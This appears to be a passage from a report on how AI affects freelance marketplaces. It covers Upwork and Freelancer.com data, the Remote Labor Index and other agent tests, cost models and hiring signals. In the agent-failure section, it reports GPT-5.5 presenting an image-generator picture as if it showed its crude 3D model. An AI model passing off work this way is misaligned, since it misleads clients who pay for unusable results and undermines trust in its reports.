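About 98% of the estimated effect is the loss of non-AI work. The calculation assumes that without ChatGPT, AI posts and other posts would have changed by the same number, which is hardly plausible when there were 15 AI posts a day and about 2,600 others. Comparing percentages would be more sensible. AI posts almost doubled, while all other posts fell by more than a quarter. Since AI posts made up only 1.7% of the total after the release, their growth replaced very little of the work lost on Freelancer.com.

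The length of a study also affects its results. In the first eight months, clients were still finding out what ChatGPT could do, and most had access only to fairly weak models. A longer study includes better models and more users, but a single average can hide a growing effect. If the loss of exposed work grew steadily from zero in December 2022 to 14% in March 2026, the average loss would be 7%, the same as the figure reported for Siddiq and Zhang. Their result therefore doesn't show that the market had settled at a 7% loss.

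### The disagreement over programmers

The studies' findings are broadly similar for writing and translation but differ for programming. Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in programming job posts, while Qiao and colleagues found more work and higher earnings for web developers.

Part of the difference may come from what the studies counted, since the number of posts can fall while a larger share of them leads to a hire. Qiao and colleagues also found that the total amount of web development bought on their marketplace rose, so the difference can't all be because weaker developers left and the remaining ones shared the work. The marketplaces may also differ in the kind of programming they offer. One with more projects to build software for large companies could easily show a different trend from one with more jobs fixing small businesses' websites.

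Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT led freelancers who had mainly done other work to bid for programming jobs, presumably because they could now write code with its help. Those with better ratings and higher earnings per bid were the most likely to switch, and those who switched earned more as a result. The switch also made programming more crowded. Demand fell in programming as it did in other exposed work, but the number of freelancers competing for jobs fell much less in programming.

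Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a model of competing freelancers. AI lowers the cost of doing a job, which helps freelancers, but it also reduces what clients will pay, because they could use the AI themselves. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the AI has become.

A simplified version has two freelancers selling similar work. The price starts at the most any client would pay, *a*, and drops by $1 for each job the two sell. Each job takes time and effort worth *c* to the freelancer. If each chooses how much work to take on given what the other does, each sells (*a* − *c*) ÷ 3 jobs and makes a profit equal to the square of that number. The figures below are invented.

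| | Most a client would pay (*a*) | Cost per job (*c*) | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $40 | 20 | $400 |
| With a useful AI tool | $94 | $25 | 23 | $529 |
| With a much better one | $74 | $20 | 18 | $324 |

The first tool saves the freelancers $15 a job and lowers what clients will pay by $6, so the freelancers gain. The second saves them another $5 but lowers what clients will pay by $20, which leaves them worse off. Qiao and colleagues use the term "inflection point" for the point where further progress starts to hurt freelancers. In their account, AI had already passed it for translation by late 2022, but not for web development.

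They tested the idea by adding eleven more kinds of work and measuring the effects of GPT-4, the stronger AI model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Freelancers gained from both releases in some kinds of work, lost from both in others, and gained from the first but lost from the second in still others. Their model predicts that freelancers in a given kind of work will not lose first and gain later, and none did. But this is a fairly weak test, because the releases were less than four months apart and such a reversal had little time to appear.

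AI may since have passed that point for much routine programming. Vollna, a data company cited by 虎嗅网, counted more than 2.2 million Upwork jobs and found that posts fell 27% in IT and networking, 32% in writing and 20% in translation in 2025. Posts declined in 11 of the 12 main categories. These year-on-year changes have no comparison group, so they include the effects of a weak economy and anything else that discouraged clients from hiring.

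AI has also created programming jobs. On Freelancer.com, about half of the posts that mentioned ChatGPT were for building it into software, and only about a quarter were for content such as articles. Freelance programmers who sold simple website repairs have therefore likely had a very different experience since 2022 from those who can connect a language model to a company's customer records, although most statistics would group them together.

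### Other explanations for the decline

Several other things happened to freelance marketplaces around the time of ChatGPT's release. Registrations and job posts had surged during the pandemic as businesses moved online, and some of that demand was bound to disappear. On Freelancer.com, total posts fell 28% after ChatGPT's release, from about 2,620 a day to 1,890.

The US Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by May 2023, which made it harder for young technology companies to raise money. These companies hire many programmers and relatively few proofreaders, so higher rates could have reduced posts for programming jobs more than posts for the comparison jobs, and made ChatGPT look more harmful to programmers than it was.

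Upwork switched to a flat 10% fee in May 2023, a few months into the period that Hui and colleagues studied. It had previously taken 20% of the first $500 a freelancer earned from each client, 10% of the next $9,500 and 5% of anything above that. The change let freelancers keep more of their pay from small jobs but less from large, long-running clients. Writing jobs tend to be small, so the new fee should have helped most writers and is a poor explanation for their losses. It may have contributed to the larger losses among top freelancers if the researchers measured earnings after fees.

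These alternative explanations are least convincing for writing and translation, where several teams found declines using different data and comparison groups. Hui and colleagues also found a loss of similar size among designers after image generators came out, months before ChatGPT. An economic downturn would have had to hit designers first and writers later to produce the same pattern. For programming, higher interest rates remain a serious alternative explanation.

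More recent figures are harder to interpret. In August 2026, Upwork cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $730 million and $750 million, and said it expected faster automation and no improvement in the labour market. But Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search results, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026). Upwork loses revenue when clients don't find its site, even if they hire freelancers elsewhere for work that AI can't do.

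### Contracts of $500 or less

Upwork now acknowledges that AI is taking some of its business. In *UPWK 1Q 2026 Conference Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), the company's chief executive told investors that, starting in late February, worries about war and political instability had slowed the growth of expensive contracts, and AI had reduced the number of contracts worth $500 or less. Small contracts had already been declining, but automation had sped up.

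The company's finance chief also blamed tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates, and said some small customers had turned to AI because they were short of money. If so, the loss can't be divided neatly between AI and the economy, because a client who would normally have paid $200 for a product description may try a chatbot in a bad year and never go back to hiring freelancers.

Upwork's decisions may also have reduced the number of small contracts, since its fee for opening a contract takes up a larger share of a small job's value and it has been pursuing larger customers. Upwork says AI reduced small contracts, which is believable, but it has not published a comparison that separates the effect of AI from the effects of these changes.

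To estimate how much more it could lose, Upwork had an AI system judge which tasks within its jobs AI could automate. Upwork concluded that about 10% of spending on the site, or about $400 million a year based on the 2025 total, goes to work at high risk, down from 11% a year earlier. It presented the decline as good news, but the share would also fall if clients had already moved the riskiest work to AI. Upwork also counts a job as safe if most of its tasks are hard to automate, but if AI can do 40% of the job, the client may still buy fewer hours.

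AI-related work on Upwork was worth more than $300 million a year by early 2026 and was growing by over 40%, but the company's chief executive said AI's overall effect on the business was slightly negative for the time being. In the third quarter, Upwork reported $112 million of work by freelancers with AI skills, up 55% from a year earlier. All work on the platform totaled $914 million, compared with an average of about $1 billion a quarter in 2025.

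If the third quarter of 2025 was close to that average, all other work fell about 14%, from about $930 million to $800 million. Some of this may be relabelling, because a web developer who adds AI skills to her profile could move her existing clients' spending into AI work. The average contract was 9% larger than a year earlier, which suggests the number of contracts fell by about 16%. Contracts of $100,000 or more grew 7%.

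### The OpenAI and Upwork report

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of how AI is changing freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* says clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work, combining skills in new ways and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects.

AI-related posts offered larger budgets mainly for fixed-price jobs. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other posts in the same subcategory and month. For hourly jobs, the posted rate was only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts with recorded time, AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

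Most of the larger budget may therefore pay for more work. If AI-related fixed-price jobs also took 41% longer, a budget 52% higher would mean about 8% more per hour:

1.52 ÷ 1.41 = 1.08

This is only a rough guide, because the hours come from a different set of contracts. The budgets and rates are what clients offered, which may differ from what freelancers received. The data run to April 2026 and show only associations. A freelancer can't conclude from them that adding AI to her services would raise her income, because clients with more money may be more likely to ask for AI.

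The 1.5% difference is much smaller than the figure Upwork used to advertise. In 2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* put the hourly premium for AI-related work at more than 40%. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) repeated the figure and reported that earnings from AI work had risen 25% in a year.

The earlier comparison set AI-related work against everything else on the site, which includes a lot of low-paid work that has little to do with AI. Suppose programmers earn $50 an hour and data entry workers $10, whether or not the job involves AI. If programming makes up 80% of AI-related work and half of other work, the averages are:

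AI-related work: 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $10 = $42

Other work: 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30

Clients appear to offer 40% more for AI-related work, but an earlier figure for 2025, based on what freelancers earned, showed no premium for using AI. Because the two figures measure different things, the true premium in 2025 may not have been zero. Still, a data entry worker probably would not have raised their pay by 40% by learning to use ChatGPT.

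Zhu and colleagues found that the typical minimum budget for AI-related posts on Freelancer.com was 42% higher than for other posts. This comparison has a similar weakness, because about 69% of the AI posts were in IT and software, which tends to pay well. The AI posts also attracted 88% more bids, so freelancers faced more competition for the larger budgets.

Some types of AI-related work now pay less per contract. 虎嗅网 reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%. Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65%, but a freelancer with the same number of contracts as a year earlier would have earned less.

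Both companies have a commercial interest in how people understand these numbers. OpenAI sells the technology whose effects it is measuring and benefits if people believe the technology creates larger projects for freelancers. Upwork wants freelancers to keep paying to bid and clients to keep hiring. The two companies are also business partners. In April 2026, Upwork launched an app that lets businesses find freelancers and draft job posts inside ChatGPT (The AI Economy, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*, 2026).

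That doesn't make the report wrong, and the 1.5% figure doesn't make either company look good. Upwork's statements about losing small contracts are also fairly credible because they disappointed its investors. In 2025, the company called the replacement of freelancers by AI "limited and transitional". A year later, it lowered its revenue forecast twice and announced that it would cut about 24% of its own staff.

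## AI agents tested on paid freelance projects

Marketplace data show how clients have already reacted to AI, but AI's effect is hard to separate from those of interest rates, fees and search traffic. Researchers can measure AI's abilities more directly by giving an agent a job that a client once paid for and checking whether the result is good enough. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino et al., 2025) did this with software jobs from Upwork to see whether language models could earn $1 million.

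Most freelance categories are outside software development. The Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, and the labelling vendor Scale AI therefore built the Remote Labor Index from a much wider range of work, including architecture, video and music.

### How researchers bought 240 finished projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, researchers started with Upwork's list of 64 categories of work, removed those that didn't suit the test, and posted a job in each remaining category asking freelancers to sell them past work. The freelancers they hired had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. The researchers paid an average of $41 per project, a small fraction of what the original clients had paid.

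The researchers kept 207 of the projects they bought this way. They also got permission to use 33 pieces of work they had found online, and bought or commissioned seven projects of rarer kinds. These add up to 247, but the final set has 240, so a few were probably dropped in the last round of checks.

The 240 projects had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because of a few very large projects, the most expensive of which cost $22,500. The average length is close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. The freelancers reported these hours and prices, and some had to estimate them. They also chose which projects to offer and probably offered some of their better work, which would make the standard harder to meet than on an ordinary job.

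The projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest groups, and a few projects involve data entry or data analysis. The researchers left out:

- work that requires physical presence, teamwork or conversation with the client, such as photography, project management and tutoring
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking
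- software that judges couldn't open in a web browser, such as desktop and mobile apps
- most legal work, because the files contain personal data
- content writing, because AI could already do many of the projects
- copying data from low-traffic websites or sites that forbid bots.

Leaving out content writing lowers agents' scores, while leaving out work with clients and teams probably raises them. The rule against client and team work would probably have excluded the town budget job described earlier.

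### What the agent receives and how judges decide

An agent receives the written brief, the client's files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. In one project, it has to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone and deliver a 3D model with realistic images in rose and yellow gold. In another, the only client file is a voice recording, and the agent has to make a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company.

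The agent is instructed not to ask questions. The researchers edited the briefs to include everything needed, which makes them clearer than many real job posts. But the agent can't show the client a draft and revise it, as a freelancer on a real job can.

Three trained judges independently compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. If the professional's work has small flaws, judges allow the agent similar ones. The researchers first tried giving judges detailed marking criteria, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

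Judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each approved 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time:

0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every result that judges had passed. Two of them also evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that judges had wrongly rejected. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

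### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5. Some accounts, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give the earlier figure of 16.1%. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and the earlier figure covered only those. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

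Anthropic reported the 41.3% score when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists the next-highest scores in the same comparison as 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early December, 41.3% still appeared to be the highest published score.

The leading score has doubled about every three months. That can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring it to 83% and the next would pass 100%.

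Better models account for only part of the rise to July 2026, because the researchers also gave the agents far more resources. In the first round, an agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average, and some agents had a one-hour limit. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. A client who gives the same model a quick instruction in a chat window would probably get worse results.

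### What agents do well and how they fail

The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. For example, agents could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or make a Halloween advert from a client's recipe photos.

In a review of about 400 evaluations, the researchers found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some results had several problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Others drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Many of the mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file, but agents were bad at checking their own work.

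By July 2026, agents were producing more detailed 3D models, more accurate floor plans, and smoother animations that better matched the sound. The Center for AI Safety still judged that no client would accept Fable 5's ring, advert or floor plan as finished work. The ring looked convincing at first, but not on a close look at the prongs that hold the stone. These examples predate Fable 5.2, so they show where agents were improving but not what the best agent can do now.

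Some failures have become harder to notice. In the floor plan project, which included redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show the agent's 3D model, which was crude and had no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid for a model they couldn't use.

The researchers tried replacing the human judges with an AI one, but it approved far too much work. They adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models, then used it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved were unacceptable. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but a client would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to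 pay.

Projects that would take a person longer were no harder for agents. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at some tasks that people do quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or playing a real-time game to test it.

An agent can do much of a job and still fail it. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later test, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, which is closer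 to how a client decides whether to accept finished work.

### Upwork's test on simple jobs

In November 2025, Upwork (2025) published the first results of its own test of AI agents on more than 300 jobs that clients had paid for on its site. Upwork chose simple, clearly defined jobs that an agent had a reasonable chance of completing. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on Upwork, or under $240 million a year. About 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. Expert freelancers wrote marking criteria for each job, reviewed the agents' work and suggested corrections.

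Upwork's headline finding was that human help raised agents' completion rates by "up to 70%", though most of the increases were smaller. The increase is relative to the rate an agent achieved alone, so a 70% increase would take an agent from completing 30 jobs in 100 to completing 51.

The tech news site AIgazine gives three examples.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed with an expert's help | Increase in percentage points | Increase relative to the agent alone |
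|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 93% | 29 | 45% |
| GPT-5, on engineering jobs | 30% | 50% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 31% | 14 | 82% |

Gemini gained the fewest points but had the largest relative increase, 82%, because it started from a low rate. That is higher than Upwork's stated maximum, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or measure something slightly different.

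Overall, experts rescued roughly one in five of the jobs that agents had failed, and even the strongest model completed only 51% with help, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. If the one-in-five figure applies to that model, it must have completed about 39% alone:

39% + 0.2 × 61% = 51%

Its relative gain would then be about 31%, less than half the headline figure.

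Even that gain may not all come from the expert. Upwork didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without help, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. If one failed job in ten would have succeeded on an unaided retry, the expert's advice would account for only half of the improvement.

eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans* reports that experts typically spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback. If one round fixes one failed job in five, each additional finished job takes 100 minutes of an expert's time, which costs $50 at $30 an hour. Hiring a freelancer for a $20 job would be cheaper than paying an expert to coach an agent through it, but coaching could be worthwhile on a $200 job. Upwork has a commercial interest in promoting this kind of teamwork.

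GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects and 30% of Upwork's engineering jobs. Upwork's jobs were much simpler, and agents only had to satisfy written criteria, not match a professional's finished work. Any estimate of how much freelance work AI can do therefore depends heavily on who chose the jobs and how they were marked.

### Why a 40% automation rate does not mean 40% fewer jobs

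Suppose clients want 100 projects done, and each would take a freelancer ten hours at $20 an hour, which is close to the median project in the Remote Labor Index. An agent with a 40% automation rate tries every project first.

In this example, each attempt by the agent costs $50, the standard budget limit in the July test, although many attempts would cost less. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for Fable 5.2's output, so $50 buys 1.25 million output tokens, not counting the cost of the text the model reads.

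Someone also has to check all 100 results, because nobody knows in advance which 40 are good. The Remote Labor Index judges took 11.4 minutes on average, but they had a professional's version to compare with and could stop at the first serious fault, so the example allows an hour per check, at $20. Freelancers then redo the 60 failed projects from the beginning.

| | Freelancers only | Agent tries first |
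|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempts | $0 | $5,000 |
| Checking | $0 | $2,000 |
| Freelancers' projects | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$20,000** | **$19,000** |
| **Paid human hours** | **1,000** | **700** |

Paid work falls by 30% rather than 40% because checking replaces some of the lost hours. Clients save only 5% because they pay for the 60 failed attempts as well as the 40 successful ones. The Remote Labor Index researchers also calculate the saving from using agents across their whole set of projects, but they count an agent's cost only where it succeeds and leave out checking. Their method would give a saving of 30% in this example.

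When projects become cheaper, clients may order more of them. If they order 1% more for every 1% fall in cost, they will order 105 projects at the new price. The projects take an average of seven paid hours each, so total work is 735 hours, 26.5% less than before.

The results are very different if the agent costs only $10 per attempt and a freelancer can repair a failed draft in five hours instead of starting again.

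| Assumptions | Change in cost per project | Hours if demand stays the same | Hours if orders rise 1% per 1% fall in cost | Hours if orders rise 2% per 1% fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per attempt, failures redone | −5% | 700 | 735 | 770 |
| $10 per attempt, failures redone | −25% | 700 | 875 | 1,050 |
| $10 per attempt, failures repaired | −55% | 400 | 620 | 840 |

At the same 40% automation rate, paid work could fall by 60% or rise by 5%. The rate can understate the loss of work because nearly finished projects don't count toward it, even though one may halve the time a freelancer needs.

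The size of the extra demand is the hardest part to estimate. If design work became cheaper, a firm with one logo would be unlikely to order a second, but it might order many more product videos. The larger budgets for AI-related work in OpenAI and Upwork's November report don't show how clients respond to a lower price.

The automation rate also affects whether clients use an agent at all. In the first version of the example, each attempt costs $70 including the check and saves $200 if it works. Trying the agent is worthwhile when

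chance of success × $200 > $70

or when the chance is above 35%. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the expected saving is only $31.60, so a client who tried it on every project would have lost money unless each attempt cost less than $11.60. At 41.3%, the expected saving is $82.60. A client could therefore have had good reason to ignore agents in July and start using them in November.

Clients can also use the agent on only some projects. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of one half of the projects, perhaps audio editing and charts, and on 10% of the other half. A client who uses it only on the first half gets 35 successes and spends $16,500 in total, saving 17.5% instead of 5%. Paid human work is still 700 hours, because the client checks 50 fewer results but freelancers do five more projects. The lost hours then all come from people who edit audio or make charts.

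Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, but professionals had earned only $1,720 for them, or 1.2% of the total paid for all the projects. If agents still succeed more often on cheaper projects, a 40% automation rate would cover less than 40% of the total pay.

Applying results from 240 test projects to a whole marketplace adds more uncertainty, because agents may do much better on the excluded writing jobs and much worse on work that involves talking to clients. Freelancers can also use the agents themselves. If a video editor wins a $200 job, has an agent make the first version and spends three hours correcting it, Upwork records one job at the same price as before. She and other editors who work this way can use the time they save, seven hours in her case, to look for more jobs.

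## How clients choose among workers they do not know

A freelancer who finishes a job early with an AI agent still has to persuade a stranger to hire her for the next one. The client sees her price, profile, ratings and proposal, often alongside those of fifty other applicants. Economists call this information a signal if it helps the client guess what isn't visible, such as how carefully she works. Newcomers have few signals to offer. One is a well-written proposal, which almost anyone can now produce with AI.

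### What a first job is worth

Freelancers with good ratings get more work, but that doesn't prove that ratings help, because clients may have been hiring the better freelancers anyway. To separate the two explanations, Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 workers at random for data entry on oDesk, one of the sites that later became Upwork. Because she chose them at random, they should have been no better on average than those she passed over. She then gave some of them a detailed public review and others only a coarse one.

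The workers she hired did substantially better at finding work afterwards, and detailed reviews also improved their prospects. Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons (2013), in *Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries*, cite an earlier version of the experiment as evidence that even a little verified experience can also raise wages. The workers who received the two kinds of review had done data entry for the same client and gained much the same practice, so the difference between the groups must come from what later clients could read about them.

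If a first job is worth so much, why don't more clients offer one? Pallais argues that the client pays to discover a newcomer's ability, while the newcomer gets the benefit once the result is public. Here is an invented example. A freelancer with good ratings charges $60 for work worth $100 to the client, who gains $40. A newcomer asks for only $30. Half of all newcomers do equally good work, and the other half produce something useless that wastes $20 of the client's time. The client's average gain from hiring a newcomer is

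0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $20 − $30 = $10

so trying one costs the client $30 compared with the safe choice. But a newcomer who does well and gets a good review can charge $60 from then on. Over the next five jobs that is an extra $150, or $75 on average, given the even chance of failure. The trial is worth more to the newcomer than it costs the client. To make it worthwhile for the client, though, the newcomer would have to work for nothing, which few people can afford and which might look suspicious. Each client therefore prefers to let somebody else do the testing.

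Some of the newcomer's $75 may come at the expense of freelancers who would otherwise have won those five jobs, so the market as a whole gains less. Reviews have the same problem, because a careful one takes the client several minutes to write and mostly helps other people.

### Work histories and applicants from poorer countries

Agrawal and colleagues studied who benefits most from a track record, using 420,833 applications for 14,617 jobs on oDesk in January 2012. The clients were all in richer countries, and each job drew applicants from both richer and poorer countries and went to one person. Applicants from poorer countries sent 87% of the applications but got only 66.5% of the jobs. Even after the researchers allowed for education, test scores, bids and nearly everything else a client could see, these applicants' odds of being hired were little more than half those of applicants from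 richer countries.

The table shows how often an application succeeded, before any such adjustment. Four earlier jobs on the site was the median.

| Applicant's earlier jobs on oDesk | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| More than four | 11.4% | 3.7% |

Among applicants from poorer countries, those with a longer history were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with a shorter one. Among applicants from richer countries, they were about 70% more likely to succeed. The richer group still gained more in percentage points, so the gap between the groups was wider among experienced applicants. Applicants from poorer countries sent about 59 applications per job won if they had a shorter history and 27 if they had a longer one. For applicants from richer countries, the figures were about 15 and 9.

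Experienced freelancers may also be better at the work, and those from poorer countries may learn more from their first few jobs. Agrawal and colleagues give two reasons to think that information matters more than skill. The extra benefit of experience for freelancers from poorer countries was larger when the client had hired on the site before, which suggests that clients learn how to read a work history. It was also larger on fixed-price jobs, where the client couldn't monitor the freelancer's hours. If experience mainly improved skills, it should help about equally on hourly and fixed-price jobs. The published version, *Does standardized information in online markets disproportionately benefit job applicants* (2016), treats monitoring as a substitute for a verified history.

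Work history didn't remove the disadvantage for applicants from poorer countries. Among applicants with 19 or more earlier jobs, those from richer countries were still about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Software development was an exception, since experience there helped both groups equally.

### Turning 49,610 profiles into numbers

All this evidence predates ChatGPT. If AI lets a mediocre copywriter produce decent copy, clients may have less reason to pay for a degree or a long list of good reviews. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for such a change in the same Upwork contracts that showed the 7% fall in demand described earlier. They collected 201,857 profiles in March 2026 and kept those of 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. They examined which parts of a profile were associated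 with more work.

They divided each profile into four parts:

- self-description, including the freelancer's title, summary, skill tags and country
- credentials, meaning education, employment and portfolio
- reputation, meaning earlier Upwork contracts, clients' comments, scores and badges
- price, meaning the posted hourly rate.

A language model converted the text in each of the first three parts into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, but texts with similar meanings get similar lists. As a check, Siddiq and Zhang paired each freelancer with the one whose self-description had the most similar list. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs.

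For each quarter, the researchers fitted a formula that used all these numbers to predict how many contracts each freelancer won. The formula accounted for about a third of the variation between freelancers. The rest depended on things it left out, such as proposals, search rankings and luck.

The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide a prediction among the four parts. In an invented example with two parts, the average freelancer wins 2.0 contracts a quarter. For one freelancer, a formula that uses only reputation predicts 3.0, one that uses only price predicts 2.4, and one that uses both predicts 3.2. Reputation adds 1.0 to the prediction if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after price, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after reputation, so its contribution is 0.3. Together they account for the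 full difference of 1.2 between this freelancer and the average. With four parts, the researchers needed 16 formulas per quarter to cover every combination.

Finally, they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with more and less exposure to AI. The table compares translation, the most exposed field, with a field that has no exposure.

| | Whole period after release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
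|---|---|---|
| Self-description | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |

### What the 7.8% measures

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, describes the three signals as about 7.8% less important in predicting who gets work. The figure measures how much less these parts of a profile add to the predicted number of contracts, though the summary's wording makes it sound as if clients care 7.8% less about quality.

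Most of that decline was unavoidable because the four contributions add up to the prediction. When freelancers in exposed fields win 7% fewer contracts, the contributions must fall by about 7% in total. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on how the decline was divided. The contributions of all three signals fell by similar amounts, while the contribution of price rose.

But that division has a simpler explanation. A translator's title, past jobs and earlier contracts all mention translation. When clients buy fewer translations, the formula associates those words with fewer contracts and lowers the contribution of all three parts. It would do so even if clients chose among translators exactly as they did before. A rate of $25 an hour reveals much less about someone's trade, so the contribution of price would fall little.

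The increase for price is also hard to interpret because the main formula gives price the same weight in every field in a given quarter. If clients across the whole site moved towards cheaper freelancers, price's contribution would rise most in fields where rates are low, whatever their exposure to AI. A more flexible formula that can weight price differently by field gave nearly the same increase, 1.0%, which is somewhat reassuring.

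A more direct test in the same paper compares groups of freelancers. Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones, and expensive freelancers won more than cheap ones. Afterwards, in the most exposed field, the lead of strong profiles shrank by 6.2% relative to an unexposed field, and by 10.3% in the final year. The lead of expensive freelancers shrank by 3.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and by 7.9% in the final year.

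UCLA Anderson Review reports the last figure as a 7.9% increase in contracts won by cheaper workers, but the gap between cheap and expensive workers can narrow without either group winning more contracts. For example, if expensive translators lost 15% of their contracts and cheap ones lost 8%, the gap would narrow by nearly 8%.

To check how often such results would arise by chance, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among Upwork's 102 subcategories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the whole period, 35% of the shuffles produced at least as large a change for strong profiles, and 41% did for price. For the final year, the shares were 17% and 12%. Neither result is convincing alone, but only 0.5% of the shuffles matched both final-year results, which is better evidence that something changed in the exposed fields.

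### The problem with a single snapshot

The researchers saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, but used it to explain hiring as far back as 2021. This matters little for degrees, or for freelancers' reputations, which the researchers rebuilt for each quarter from earlier contracts and reviews. Titles, summaries and skill tags are less reliable, because freelancers may have rewritten them since 2022, perhaps with ChatGPT.

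Price is the most serious difficulty, since the argument depends on which freelancers were cheap at the time. Siddiq and Zhang compared the rates posted in 2026 with what freelancers had earned on hourly contracts before ChatGPT, and found a correlation of 0.85. One freelancer's hourly earnings typically varied by about $8 over the period, while posted rates varied between freelancers by about $46. The 2026 rates are therefore decent evidence of who was relatively expensive. But $8 is a large change for someone who charges $15, and 61% of the contracts were fixed-price, with no hourly rate to check.

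Mistakes in price could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a translator charged $40 in 2022, lost clients and cut her rate to $20. She appears in the data as cheap throughout, so her losses are counted as losses for cheap freelancers, which hides any move by clients towards them. Another translator may have won more work by cutting his rate. He also appears as cheap throughout, so clients seem to have moved towards people who were already cheap.

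The snapshot also leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026. If translators with weak profiles were more likely to leave, those who remained would be the ones who had kept finding work. The gap between strong and weak profiles would then seem to narrow even if clients' preferences hadn't changed.

The choice of fields that count as unexposed is a separate problem. The scores estimate what a language model can do without other software. Translation scores 0.8. Graphic design scores 0 and back-end software development 0.053, although image generators and coding tools have affected both. If AI has weakened the same signals in design and programming, the comparison understates its effect.

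The data also can't show whether individual clients changed their minds. Perhaps the clients who cared most about credentials stopped posting translation jobs, and those who remained had always looked for a low price. The result is much the same for a translator with twenty years of experience, but if those clients did leave, a better profile would not bring them back.

### Proposals that anyone can tailor

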